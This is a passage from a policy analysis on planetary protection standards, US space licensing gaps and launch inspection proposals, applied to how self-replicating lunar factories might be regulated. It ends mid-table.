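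Some categories still use probability limits. A Mars orbiter must have at most a 1 per cent chance of hitting the planet in its first 20 years and at most a 5 per cent chance over the next 30, or else be as clean as a lander. For icy worlds, the chance of putting a living microbe anywhere warmer than –28°C must stay below 1 in 10,000 over 1,000 years. No known Earth organism can multiply below that temperature.

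Mars landers have a limit on *bioburden*, the number of living microbes on a spacecraft, which is estimated by sampling. An ordinary lander may carry up to 300,000 spores on its surfaces, averaging no more than 300 per square metre. The limit rises to 500,000 when spores sealed inside materials and joints are included. COSPAR notes that these figures evolved from a 1 in 10,000 probability. A lander that looks for living organisms, or enters a "special region" where Earth microbes might be able to multiply, may carry only 30 spores on its surfaces. Its builders can apply that limit to the whole craft or just to the parts that touch the samples or the region.

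For planetary protection, a spore is any microbe that survives 15 minutes at 80°C and then grows in a laboratory dish at 32°C within 72 hours. Biologists have grown less than 1 per cent of the kinds of single-celled organisms found in nature, so this test misses most of what is on a spacecraft. It can also miss microbes that tolerate radiation and vacuum but not heat, and those could be the most likely to survive the trip.

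The spore count is still useful because it is a repeatable measure of cleanliness. Two laboratories that follow the same procedure can compare their results without agreeing on the chance of growth on Mars. For the strictest limit, 30 spores, engineers calculate the final number by counting the spores before sterilisation and dividing by the known effect of the treatment. For example, 300,000 spores and a ten-thousandfold reduction give 30.

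The 2026 policy, which COSPAR's governing Bureau approved in November 2025, mainly revised the rules for icy worlds. Earlier versions had singled out Europa and Saturn's moon Enceladus. The new one puts every icy world in Category III or IV by default, unless the mission's own team can show that the risk is low enough for Category II.

### What compliance involves

NASA's most thorough planetary protection effort was for its first Mars landers, the two Vikings launched in 1975. It cleaned them to roughly today's limit for ordinary landers, sealed each one in a protective shell and baked it at about 112°C for some 30 hours, so the designers had to choose parts that could stand the heat. A common estimate is that planetary protection took about a tenth of the project's roughly $1 billion budget. No other NASA spacecraft sent to Mars has had full heat sterilisation, according to EARTH Magazine's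 *Protecting planets from us*. Viking found the soil dry and chemically hostile, and in the 1990s COSPAR let landers that were not looking for life skip the baking.

Engineers now clean and heat a spacecraft's parts separately. For the Perseverance rover, launched in 2020, they wiped surfaces with alcohol in clean rooms, heated suitable parts to between 110 and 200°C and treated others with hydrogen peroxide vapour. Technicians swab the hardware during assembly, culture the samples and count what grows. NASA's planetary protection officer, who works in the agency's safety office and not for the mission, reviews the plan and the results.

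Certification is up to the national or international authority responsible for complying with the treaty, not COSPAR, according to COSPAR's page on the panel that writes the policy. COSPAR recommends that missions share their plans with it before launch, describe their procedures and calculations within six months after launch, and report within a year of the mission's end which places they may have contaminated. The panel includes members from the American, Chinese and Russian space agencies, so rivals at least discuss the same standard together.

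### Three failures

The Soviet Union said it sterilised its planetary probes, but it published few details. Western scientists doubted that the methods it described, such as treatment with gas, would kill microbes sealed inside components, and had no way to check. The Mars 2 lander crashed in November 1971, and Mars 3 landed days later and stopped transmitting within two minutes. If the doubts were justified, Earth microbes reached Mars nearly five years before the sterilised Viking landers did.

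NASA had agreed to quarantine the first astronauts to return from the Moon, in case they brought back something infectious, but the quarantine failed publicly. When Apollo 11 came down in the Pacific in July 1969, the recovery team opened the hatch because the sea was rough and the cabin was getting hot. This let the cabin air escape before the quarantine had properly begun. Wiener and Hamilton, in *Interplanetary Risk Regulation*, see this as a choice to put three identifiable and celebrated people ahead of preventing a very unlikely catastrophe. Nobody on the recovery ship knew then that the Moon was lifeless and the lapse would do no harm.

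NASA's Curiosity rover was supposed to carry its drill bits to Mars in a sterile, sealed box. Before the 2011 launch, engineers opened the box and fitted one bit to the drill because they feared that a hard landing might damage the mechanism for loading it. They did not clear this with Catharine Conley, the planetary protection officer, who found out only weeks before launch. She reclassified the mission, which required the rover to stay away from water and ice. Curiosity was heading for a dry crater, so the restriction made little difference. The positions of the planets fixed the launch date, so reclassifying the mission was much easier than changing the spacecraft.

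In two of the three cases, the people responsible broke the rule because it conflicted with something urgent. The Soviet case is more troubling for a treaty, because outsiders still cannot tell whether anyone broke the rule.

### Why scientists kept to the rules

If a Mars lander finds bacteria from its own clean room, the mission is wasted. COSPAR warns that a false sign of life could also keep returned samples in containment and lead to stricter rules for every later mission. The scientists who wanted to search for life therefore had the most to lose from a contaminated spacecraft, and they sat on the committees that designed the missions and wrote the rules.

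This interest did not depend on what anyone else did. Even if the Soviet Union had contaminated Mars, NASA still had reason to sterilise Viking, because a microbe inside the lander was far more likely to spoil its experiments than one at a crash site thousands of kilometres away. In most arms control, suspicion that the other side is cheating weakens the case for restraint, but it hardly weakened the case for sterilising Viking.

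Other conditions helped. The National Academies point out that few countries flew missions that raised planetary protection concerns, private companies flew none, and no astronauts went beyond the Moon. The United States dominated the field and pushed for high standards. NASA also requires foreign agencies that use its equipment to follow COSPAR's guidance, which gives a voluntary rule some force. By 2018 every spacefaring nation had declared that it would comply.

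A declaration doesn't prove compliance, though, and the lack of disputes is partly because no outside body routinely swabs a country's spacecraft to check. The record shows that states accepted a common standard, but it is weaker evidence that all of them met it.

### The dispute over Mars

Critics have long thought the Mars rules excessive. The astrobiologists Alberto Fairén and Dirk Schulze-Makuch argued in 2013 that meteorites have been carrying material from Earth to Mars for billions of years, so any Earth microbes that can live there have probably already arrived, and the rest are no threat. But a meteorite usually takes far longer to reach Mars than a spacecraft, and a spacecraft can drill into the places most likely to support life. Even if some Earth life reached Mars long ago, fresh contamination would make it harder to recognise.

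Isaacman's directive aims mainly to let NASA explore faster, and also to prepare for sending people. He wants to replace "procedure-heavy, prescriptive bioburden rules" with models of how microbes escape, travel and survive. A crew will carry vast numbers of microbes and can't be sterilized with heat as a spacecraft can. COSPAR accepts that crewed missions cannot keep everything sealed in, but maintains that the goals of planetary protection should not be relaxed for them.

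The directive set a baseline of 1 in 10,000 per mission and asked for recommendations by December 2026. Missions actively searching for life keep their existing requirements. On 29 September, the day the directive appeared, COSPAR's panel endorsed a similar option for Mars after a year of consultation. A mission could meet the spore limits or use a model to show that its chance of contaminating Mars over 50 years was no more than 1 in 10,000. The Bureau still had to approve the change, according to *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update* (Cowing, 2026).

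Isaacman's baseline uses the same number as the original 1964 limit, and he calls it a return to that limit, but it applies to a different event. The 1964 limit applied to carrying any living organism at all, while his applies to exposing a world to organisms that could survive and multiply there. The lander in the worked example, with 300,000 microbes on board, would easily pass his test but would certainly fail the 1964 one.

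The complaint about cost is the easiest to check. In April 2026 the European Space Agency estimated that planetary protection accounts for up to about 5 per cent of the cost of landing its Rosalind Franklin rover on Mars, and accounted for under 1 per cent for an earlier orbiter. *Towards Crewed Missions* (Blizovsky 2026, in Hebrew) points out that these figures do not show that every requirement is worth having. But they make it hard to blame the rules for holding back robotic exploration. Delays and design constraints may matter more than the direct expense, and crewed ships pose a different problem.

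Exempting missions that don't look for life makes sense if their microbes die where they land, but not if the wind carries them to a site that a later mission will search. NASA has asked an outside team called M-FORCE to review the evidence on weather, surface transport and habitability, and on whether the cleaning methods inherited from Viking work (Cowing, 2026, *NASA Establishes Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE) Tiger Team*). The team met in October and was due to report to Isaacman within weeks.

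The critics have a good case for dry sites, where even COSPAR considers growth extremely unlikely. Their proposed method is more doubtful because it multiplies factors together, which the National Research Council advised against in 2012 unless scientists know every factor and can show that the factors are independent. A spore limit may be arbitrary, but a mission team cannot meet it just by choosing a more favorable model.

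### A formula for replicators

Existing planetary protection policy would do almost nothing to restrict a self-replicating factory on the Moon. A lunar lander falls under Category II, which requires documentation but sets no technical limits, and missions to some asteroids fall under Category I, which is even less strict. COSPAR also states that its policy does not protect celestial bodies for their own sake. The policy is therefore useful here only for its method of turning a principle into a measurable standard.

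For a machine, "contamination" would mean an escape: a replicator that goes on copying itself beyond what its permit allows. The formula becomes

expected number of escapes = machines × chance that each escapes control × chance of reaching usable material × chance of copying successfully

In the worked example, the last two factors reduced the risk from microbes ten-million-fold because Mars is so hostile to bacteria. For a self-replicating machine, both factors are close to 1, because its designers choose a site with the right raw materials and build the machine to multiply there. NASA already treats the growth factor this way for Europa. The risk is then roughly the number of machines multiplied by the chance that each one escapes.

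A count of the microbes on a spacecraft before launch gives an upper limit, because their number only shrinks on the way to a habitable place. But a replicator might leave Earth as a single seed and become a million machines, so the relevant count is the largest population the permit allows. The tolerable failure rate falls as that population rises.

| Machines allowed | Highest chance of escape per machine, for a total of 1 in 10,000 |
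|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1.6 million | 1 in 16 billion |

The last row gives the population that Ellery's generation limit would allow with a tail of 13 memory cells. No engineer could show by testing that a machine fails less than once in 16 billion times, so they would have to calculate the failure rate, with all the weaknesses of the calculation for Europa.

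Suppose each machine has two safeguards, a generation counter and a lock on unauthorised copying, and each fails in one machine out of 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, both fail in one machine out of a million, and an operator could run 100 machines within the limit. But if both safeguards depend on the same software, one fault may disable them together. The chance that at least one of the 100 machines escapes is then nearly 10 per cent, about a thousand times the calculated risk. A bad update sent to every machine could disable both safeguards on all of them at once.

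The move to categories and spore counts suggests a better approach. Regulators could ask yes-or-no questions about a design, such as whether it can make its own chips and whether a software update could enable copying. They could then limit something countable, and the best candidate is probably the stock of imported parts. An inspector could weigh the components that Borgue and Hein's probe carried from Earth to tell how many more copies it could make, whatever its software did. Like a spore count, this weight is an imperfect index, but two rival governments could measure it in the same way. It stops working at full closure, when a machine makes all its own parts.

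The limit of 1 in 10,000 has no special authority. It began as a statement about heat sterilisation, and people used it to protect experiments. Governments might reasonably set a much lower limit for a machine that could take over a region of the Moon.

No version of the formula covers deliberate release, because an owner's decision to remove the limits is not a random failure with a known rate. Planetary protection could mostly ignore this, since nobody running a Mars mission wanted to contaminate the planet. The closest biological case is a microbe that a crew brings on purpose to process local materials. *A Framework for Evaluating Forward Contamination Risk for Bio-ISRU Microorganisms* (Cowing, 2026) describes early work on judging the contamination risk from such organisms, but the aim is still to prevent accidental contamination.

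Operators of self-replicating machines would also have less reason to measure honestly. Viking's scientists wanted their own spacecraft to be clean, whatever the Soviet Union did. A company with a factory on the Moon would want its competitors' machines to stay within their limits, but could profit if its own machines exceeded them. COSPAR could let the agencies flying the missions certify their own spacecraft because their scientists had reason to be strict with themselves, but a standard for replicators would need someone other than the operator to do the counting.

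## Binding private companies through national licences

Only a government can force a company to let outsiders count its machines, so an international limit on replicators would bind SpaceX or any other company through a national licence. The United States has more commercial launches than any other country and has licensed them for decades, but no American agency has clear authority over what a company does on the Moon.

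### How a treaty duty reaches a company

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty lets each state decide how to supervise its companies. A government usually passes a law against launching or operating a spacecraft without a licence, attaches conditions to the licence, and fines companies that break them. A state that passes no such law may be in breach of the treaty even if the company has broken no rule.

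Governments also license companies because they may have to pay for the damage. Under Article VII and the Liability Convention of 1972, a *launching state* is one that launches an object, arranges its launch, or provides the territory or facility, so one satellite can have several launching states. These states are liable for any damage the satellite does on the ground or to aircraft, regardless of fault, but for damage in space only if they or their companies were at fault. The Soviet Union paid Canada three million Canadian dollars after one of its nuclear-powered satellites scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978.

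Liability would do little to restrain a replicator. The convention defines damage as injury or harm to property, and a factory that spread over the best ice on the Moon might cause neither, because nobody owns the ice. Wiener and Hamilton add that the threat of having to pay afterwards is a poor deterrent to a catastrophe, because the catastrophe could destroy the institutions that would collect the money. The restraint would therefore have to come mainly from the licence, which is granted before launch.

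### Three American licences

A company planning a space mission from the United States may need three permissions.

1. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses the launch and any return to Earth. It also reviews the payload, asking other agencies whether it threatens national security, foreign policy or the country's international obligations.
2. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the radio links and checks the plans for avoiding space debris.
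3. The Office of Space Commerce, part of the Department of Commerce, licenses cameras and other sensors that observe the Earth.

These licences do not cover much of what companies now propose. The Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) lists manufacturing in space, orbital computing, satellite servicing, lunar operations and commercial space stations as outside the agencies' existing legal authority. The FAA can stop a launch but does not supervise the payload afterwards. In 2016 it cleared Moon Express's planned lunar lander, which never flew, only after the company volunteered commitments about its conduct on the Moon, because no agency could impose them.

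A licensing review can be narrow. In 2026 the FCC granted a two-year authorization for Earendil-1, a satellite that Reflect Orbital wants to use to test a mirror that reflects sunlight onto the Earth. Objectors raised the effects on astronomy, wildlife and aviation, but the FCC held that the mirror itself was mostly outside its remit. The FAA was also moving towards narrower reviews, according to Morgan Lewis' *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026). In July the FAA proposed to waive requirements of 13 environmental and natural-resource laws for commercial space licences.

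Each agency has a reasonable case for keeping to its job, since Congress set up the FCC as an expert on radio, not sunlight. But a self-replicating factory could pass every review the same way as the mirror, without anyone deciding whether it should copy itself.

### A voluntary certificate

American officials have known about this gap for years. A 2015 law required the Obama administration to propose a solution, and it proposed putting the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, in charge. Republicans in Congress preferred the Department of Commerce, and their bill nearly passed in 2018. The Biden administration sent Congress its own plan in 2023, just as a House committee was about to take up a very different bill, and both stalled, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026).

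President Trump then acted without Congress, ordering the Department of Commerce in August 2025 to propose a way of authorising missions that existing rules do not clearly cover. The result is the voluntary Space Commerce Certification. An applicant describes the spacecraft's form and composition, says when and where it will operate and when it will stop, and attests that it is not a weapon. Other agencies then have 30 days to comment, with extensions. The department must decide within 120 days, or 180 if agencies disagree, with a presumption of approval.

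An agency that wants to refuse a mission or attach a condition to it must identify a specific and compelling risk, show that the refusal or condition would work, and show that no less restrictive measure would be enough. "Generalized concerns" do not qualify. This standard is workable for satellite servicing, which has a track record. But nearly all concerns about the first self-replicating factory would be general, because nobody would have seen such a factory run.

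Supervision after approval would rely mainly on "periodic attestations" and limited reports, so the department would depend on the operator's own count of its machines. It could investigate credible signs of a breach and revoke the certificate. But a company that has its other licences may operate without a certificate. Morgan Lewis' *OSC Moves Ahead with Certification Framework for Novel Commercial Space Missions* (2026) reports that Taylor Jordan, director of the Office of Space Commerce, told a House subcommittee in July 2026 that closing the gap completely may take powers that only Congress can grant. The chairman of the full committee had not decided whether legislation was necessary.

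In November the Office of Space Commerce picked four companies for a pilot and published a draft application form, according to its *Space Commerce Certification* page. The office expects a pilot certificate to contain "recommended best practices", according to its *SCC "Frequently Asked Questions"* page. This may be a sensible way to learn, but recommendations are much weaker than a binding limit.

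### SpaceBEE: a refusal ignored

Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, wanted to collect data from remote sensors through very small satellites. In April 2017 it asked the FCC for permission to fly four, called SpaceBEEs, each a quarter the size of a standard 10-centimetre cube. The FCC refused in December because the American military's tracking network could not routinely follow objects that thin. Swarm had offered to add radar reflectors, but they would have helped only the small part of the network that used the right frequency.

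The FCC had known the design of Swarm's satellites for months and had rejected it, but it did not know that the satellites were on an Indian rocket that launched on 12 January 2018. For more than a week, Swarm exchanged signals with them from ground stations in Georgia. According to the FCC's *In the Matter of Swarm Technologies, Inc* (2018), Swarm admitted the launch only after the FCC found out. On 7 March, an FCC official told the company that its next authorization was on hold.

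No one involved in arranging the launch had checked whether the FCC had granted a radio licence. Spaceflight, the Seattle company that arranged the launch, told GeekWire that it was unaware of the refusal. The Hindu reported that Antrix, the Indian state company that sold the launch, did not consider a customer's licence at home its concern. India was nevertheless a launching state and could have been liable for a collision. The FAA does not license Indian rockets, so it did not review the payload, and the radio licence was the only American control left.

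Swarm settled in December 2018. It admitted breaking the law, paid $900,000 and accepted a five-year compliance plan. The commissioners had rejected a lower sum that their staff negotiated. One of them, Michael O'Rielly, still thought the penalty was probably too small to deter anyone and that the bad publicity would deter more (*Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly*). Three more Swarm satellites had reached orbit with the FCC's permission earlier that month, and SpaceX bought the company in 2021.

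The suspended authorization probably hurt Swarm more than the fine did, since a communications company cannot do business without radio licences. SpaceX, which runs thousands of communications satellites, would have far more to lose from a suspension if it broke the terms of a lunar licence. Suspending licences can make a company comply next time, but it cannot bring back what has already been launched, whether Swarm's four satellites or a replicator.

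The episode also improved private companies' checks on payloads. The Space Review's *Unlicensed swarms in space* (2018) described launch companies as gatekeepers. It quoted Peter Beck, the head of Rocket Lab, promising not to launch anything without the proper approvals. Rocket Lab was due to carry Swarm's next satellites. Spaceflight said it would fix its procedures. A gatekeeper is useful only if it has no stake in the payload, and SpaceX would be both launch company and customer if it sent its own factory to the Moon.

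### Beresheet: a hidden passenger

Beresheet was a lunar lander built for SpaceIL, an Israeli non-profit. SpaceX launched it from Florida in February 2019, and it crashed on the Moon on 11 April. The lander carried the Lunar Library, a DVD-sized archive supplied by the Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit. Mission officials had approved the archive without knowing that it also held human DNA and tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive drying out and exposure to space.

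Nova Spivack, the foundation's co-founder, had planned to send living things on a later flight. A few weeks before the archive was due, he and an engineer decided to add them to this one. He told nobody at SpaceIL or at Israel Aerospace Industries, which built the lander. TechSpot's *Failed Israeli lunar lander Beresheet had a secret biological payload* quotes his explanation: "Space agencies don't like last-minute changes." He revealed the addition only in August, four months after the crash.

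The FAA had reviewed the lander as a payload. SpaceIL had described its hazardous materials and its plans to take pictures and measure magnetism, according to SpaceWatch.Global. The FAA's decision, discussed in Ground Based Space Matters' *No Tardigrades Here*, did not mention tardigrades because nobody had told the agency about them. The FAA licensed SpaceX, which dealt with SpaceIL, which dealt with the foundation, and each had to rely on what the next disclosed.

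No regulator is known to have penalised Spivack or the foundation. COSPAR's rules for the Moon required little more than documentation, so an honest declaration would probably not have kept the tardigrades on Earth. Lawyers disagreed about whether the FAA should have judged the matter, and SpaceWatch.Global's article doubted that a planetary protection review was appropriate. The concealment is more worrying than the animals, because someone could as easily hide a capsule of microbes, or a memory chip with the instructions a robot needs to build more robots, and the company applying for the licence might not know.

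### The car, and private missions to Mars

On 6 February 2018, SpaceX launched its Falcon Heavy rocket for the first time. As ballast, the rocket carried Elon Musk's own Tesla sports car, which SpaceX had not sterilised, into an orbit around the Sun that crosses the orbit of Mars.

Musk had publicly announced the plan two months before the flight, and the FAA's licence, issued four days before launch, named the "modified Tesla Roadster" as the payload. The FAA allowed the flight, and no penalty followed, because the car was not due to visit any planet and no American rule required a private company to sterilise it. American law was clearer about filming the Earth from a spacecraft than about carrying microbes on one. In March, SpaceX cut off the video from a different launch because of the remote-sensing rules, which apply to cameras that can see the Earth from orbit.

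The astronomer Hanno Rein and colleagues simulated the car's path and put its chance of hitting the Earth within a million years at about 6 per cent, and of hitting Venus at 2.5 per cent. For planetary protection, the car mainly shows that a regulator can know exactly what a company is sending into space and still have no rule to apply.

The same problem would arise with a private landing on Mars. NASA can require its own missions and its contractors to follow planetary protection rules, but it does not issue licences. The National Academies therefore urged Congress in 2018 to give an agency authority over private missions that raise contamination concerns. Congress has not done so, and Isaacman's directive of September 2026 governs NASA but not companies flying independently. The main safeguard for such a company's mission would be the FAA's payload review, in which the government could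 argue that contaminating Mars would violate Article IX. The new certificate might help, because the risk of violating an international obligation is one of the few grounds for refusing it. But NASA's review under the proposal concerns the safety of government spacecraft, so the State Department would probably have to raise the objection.

### Choosing the most lenient state

A company that dislikes its own government's rules may look for another government to regulate it. Shipowners have long done this by registering vessels in countries such as Panama and Liberia. The Outer Space Treaty leaves room for the same practice because it requires the "appropriate" state to supervise a company without defining "appropriate". That could be the state where the company is incorporated, where its controllers are based, or where the spacecraft is registered. Under Article VIII, the state of registry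 keeps jurisdiction over the spacecraft wherever it goes.

Satellite companies already use small states to claim radio frequencies and orbits. Only governments can file such claims with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates them. In the late 1980s Tonga, a country of about 100,000 people, filed for 16 orbital positions above the equator. After other users protested, it received fewer and leased some of them out. In 2021 Rwanda filed for 327,320 satellites, in plans linked to the American entrepreneur Greg Wyler. A filing secures a place in the queue but is not a licence to launch, and many filings never lead to a satellite. If all of these satellites were launched, however, Rwanda probably could not supervise them.

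Data centres in orbit would make national licensing matter more. In early 2026 SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to operate up to a million of them, Blue Origin filed for 51,600 and the start-up Starcloud filed for 88,000. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* warns that AI developers might exploit uncertainty about whose rules apply. A parent company in one country could register its satellites in a second, launch from a third and sell computing to customers in a fourth.

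The state of registry would have jurisdiction over such a data centre, but it might have no rules about AI, or no staff to enforce them. Other governments could still set conditions on the company's access to their customers, as the FCC does for foreign satellite operators that want to serve the American market. They would have less leverage over a lunar factory that used its output to build more of itself and sold nothing on Earth.

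For now, a replicator's owner would gain little by moving the payload to a lenient state. Very few countries have rockets that can land heavy equipment on the Moon, and their governments can review any payload that uses them. Israel's Beresheet, for example, needed the FAA's clearance because it flew on an American rocket. The SpaceBEEs reached orbit because India did not ask about the American refusal. If the few states with heavy rockets agreed to ask for proof of a home licence, and to apply a common minimum standard where the home state had none, a flag of convenience would be much less useful. The arrangement would fail if one of them skipped these checks to attract business.

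### Licensing a lunar factory

If SpaceX asked to send robots, a smelter and a machine shop to the Moon to build more robots there, several US government offices would each see part of the plan.

| Review | What the office would see before launch | What it could do about copying later |
|---|---|---|
| FAA launch licence and payload review | The payload's size, hazards and intended operations | Nothing on the Moon, but it could block further shipments |
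| FCC radio licence | Frequencies, transmitters and debris plans | Restrict the radio links |
| Remote-sensing licence | Sensors that observe the Earth, if there are any | Nothing |
| Voluntary certificate | The equipment's form and composition, and the planned operations | Demand a new application or revoke the certificate |

No office would routinely examine the engineering design or the software. The FAA would come closest, because it asks what a payload is for and could consult engineers at NASA. But "build and maintain equipment on the lunar surface" would truthfully describe both an ordinary workshop and a replicator. To tell them apart, officials would have to ask whether the machines can make all their own parts, which no current rule requires them to do.

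The certificate could even make expansion easier to approve. One application can cover several space objects, whether or not they are launched together, if the applicant can foresee what they will do. The clause makes sense for a fleet of satellites, but a factory's owner might argue that it also covers every robot the factory builds, since the owner had planned them all from the start.

A harder case is a software update that turns ordinary robots into replicators after launch. If SpaceX had a certificate, it would have to give the department "timely notice" of any material change, including a change in mission design or operational concept. Officials would then either amend the certificate or require a new one, but the proposal does not clearly require the company to wait for their decision. If SpaceX had no certificate, it would need no approval for the copying itself, and would need new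 permission only if the update affected something another licence covered, such as the radio frequencies.

The radio licence might roughly show growth in the number of robots, because each new robot that transmitted by radio would be a new transmitter. It would not cover robots that communicated by cable or laser, which the FCC does not license.

Congress could close most of these gaps with a short law. It would require a licence for operations on other worlds, put one agency in charge, and require approval before a company enabled its machines to copy themselves, through hardware or software. The licence would have to remain in force for as long as the machines or their descendants worked, and bind anyone who bought them. Criminal penalties for concealment would help in cases like Beresheet's, where the person responsible expected an apology to be enough.

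The FAA's existing power to license launches may be the best control. If a lunar factory depended on chips or some other import from Earth, every shipment would need a launch, and every American launch needs a licence. Officials could refuse the next shipment until the company accounted for how it had used the last one. Instead of deciding once before the first launch, they would decide repeatedly over many years, each time with new evidence of what the factory had become. A company could try to send the chips on a foreign rocket, but American export rules give the government some control over that as well.

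## Inspecting payloads before launch

A national licence reassures other governments only if they trust the officials who grant it. China would have little reason to take an American official's word that a SpaceX cargo could not copy itself, and the United States would have little reason to trust a similar assurance from a Chinese official. Foreign inspectors could instead examine the cargo themselves before launch. In 1987 the Soviet Union proposed such inspections for every space launch in the world, and the United States rejected the proposal.

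### The International Space Inspectorate

The idea of inspecting launches is almost as old as spaceflight. According to UNIDIR, the General Assembly called in November 1957, six weeks after the first satellite flew, for a study of an inspection system that would keep the use of space peaceful. But Soviet leaders thought foreign inspectors would mainly be spies. In *Verification*, Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), two Soviet foreign ministry officials, admitted that this distrust had become a lasting bias. The Soviet Union's 1981 draft treaty against weapons in space included no international inspection, and its 1983 draft added only a consultative committee.

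Yuri Nazarkin, the chief Soviet delegate, reversed this policy in March 1987 at the Conference on Disarmament, a 40-nation negotiating body in Geneva. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Propose International Panel for On-Site Inspections of All Space Launches* reported that he proposed an international committee with the power to inspect every object bound for space, but that he gave no details. His delegation supplied them a year later in conference document CD/817, *Establishment of an International System of Verification of the Non-Deployment of Weapons* (1988).

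A council of all the member states would elect an Inspector-General for five years to run the Inspectorate. Teams of inspectors with diplomatic immunity would live near every launch site and check every object before technicians mounted it on its rocket. They could also visit agreed factories, laboratories, test centres and stores. The launching state would announce each flight in advance, giving the place, time, type of rocket, orbit and a general description of the payload.

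That state would keep a good deal of control. It would have to agree to the members of the team on its territory, some of whom would be its own nationals. It would also draw up the programme for each inspection, including when and where the inspectors saw the payload, and approve any instruments they brought. The Soviet delegation left blanks for negotiators to fill in for the length of notice, the size of the teams and the time allowed for inspections.

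If a state suspected that another had launched something without declaring it, the procedure had four steps:

1. The Inspectorate would pass the complaint to the accused state within 24 hours.
2. The accused state would explain itself within a number of days still to be negotiated, and the Inspectorate would forward the explanation within 24 hours.
3. If the complaining state was not satisfied, the Inspectorate could order a special inspection and would notify the accused state within 24 hours.
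4. The accused state would reply within 24 hours and would have to admit the team without delay.

Even without the blank period, these steps could take four days, about as long as a flight to the Moon. The inspectors would then search the launch site and the area where rocket parts had fallen, but the payload would be gone. Their search might prove that a launch had taken place, but it would not show whether the payload was a replicator. CD/817 also gave the Inspectorate no power to stop a launch and set no penalty for refusing an inspection.

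### Why the proposal failed

American officials doubted that the Soviet government was serious about the proposal. Thomas Barthelemy, an American delegate, told the Los Angeles Times that Moscow should first be more open about its own launches, most of which were secret. He also complained that the proposal did little about missiles, and CD/817 later exempted ballistic missiles that put nothing into orbit. Western delegates thought the proposal was aimed mainly at the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a missile defence based partly in space.

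They had grounds for suspicion. In May 1987, two months after Nazarkin's speech, the Soviet Union launched Polyus, an 80-tonne test craft for an orbiting laser weapon, which failed to reach orbit. The laser was not on board, so inspectors might have correctly reported that Polyus was unarmed. But Soviet policy was also changing. Foreign businessmen visited Baikonur, the main Soviet launch site, for the first time that summer, and in December the Soviet Union agreed to let American inspectors live beside one of its missile plants.

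The United States was not consistent either. At the same conference in April 1987, its ambassador demanded a mandatory right to inspect suspected chemical weapons sites within 48 hours. He argued that only someone who went inside a bunker could tell what was in it, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Four Hundred and Third Plenary Meeting* (1987). The same reasoning applies to a rocket's nose cone, but American officials had long been wary of revealing anything about their satellites. *Peacekeeping Satellites* recounts that in the early 1960s they rejected even advance notice of launches, fearing it would help others interfere with the satellites.

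Governments' views on inspection have tended to depend on what they stood to lose. Kokeyev and Androsov point out that in the 1920s the Soviet Union proposed disarmament inspections and the United States refused to tolerate foreign inspectors. The two had switched positions by the 1950s, and they switched back in 1987 when the issue was space.

The Conference on Disarmament's report for 1988 records other objections that did not depend on Soviet motives. Some delegations argued that virtually any object in space could serve as a weapon if steered properly. This is a serious objection to a ban on space weapons, because an ordinary satellite can destroy another by ramming it. It is much weaker against a ban on replicators, because a communications satellite cannot build a copy of itself, however it is steered. One unnamed delegation, almost certainly the American one, called any such inspectorate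 impractical. It said that existing treaties were enough and that inspections could compromise missile defences.

The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, made a narrower proposal in talks with the Americans. The two countries would launch space-based sensors only under inspection, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. This proposal also failed. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Prevention of an Arms Race* (1990), one delegation said that it had yet to see a proposal for space that was "feasible, desirable and verifiable", and that it would not join multilateral negotiations. The conference works by consensus, so one refusal was enough to block them. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and the committee has not met since 1994.

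### Inspections that governments have accepted

| Agreement | Access | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty (1959), Article VII | Any station at any time, and ships and aircraft where they load or unload | Roughly one inspection trip a year since 1963 |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967), Article XII | Any installation or vehicle on the Moon or another celestial body, on a basis of reciprocity and with reasonable notice | Never |
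| INF Treaty (1987) | One missile plant in each country around the clock, and short-notice visits to other sites | Almost 13 years at the plants, and several hundred visits elsewhere |

The Antarctic Treaty's inspection right is the broadest. Each of the treaty's voting members may appoint its own observers, and no other country can veto them. New Zealand made the first inspection in 1963, and many later trips have each covered several stations. No inspection has found a serious breach of the ban on military activity. This is encouraging but weak evidence that inspection works, because hardly anyone had a military reason to cheat in Antarctica.

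Article XII has never been used. The only people to have visited an older lander on the Moon were the crew of Apollo 12 in 1969, and that probe was also American. The article opens lunar equipment to the "representatives" of other states, but it is unclear whether a robot would count as one. If it doesn't, a state that suspected another of landing a replicator would have to send astronauts. Any visit would also come after launch, when the machines might already be multiplying.

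The INF Treaty is the most useful precedent. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. But the Soviet plant at Votkinsk went on making the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant. They checked every departing vehicle big enough to carry an SS-20 and could have eight missile canisters opened a year, but they had no right to enter the production halls. Soviet inspectors similarly monitored a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II.

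The arrangement survived some disputes. In March 1990, Soviet managers sent missiles out of Votkinsk without letting the Americans X-ray them, because the two sides had not agreed on how to use a new X-ray machine. They soon reached an agreement, and the inspections continued until May 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned cruise missile. That missile came from a different manufacturer, so inspectors at Votkinsk would probably have missed it even if the inspections had continued.

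Inspectors at Votkinsk could monitor a factory that made permitted missiles closely resembling forbidden ones because the forbidden SS-20 had a known length and diameter. They would have no such measurements to check for a replicator, which has no standard size or shape.

### What an inspector would look for

An inspector would have to infer from a cargo's contents whether it could copy itself on the Moon.

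| What to examine | Grounds for suspicion | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining equipment | It can extract most of the elements that the machines themselves contain | Making oxygen, fuel and building material |
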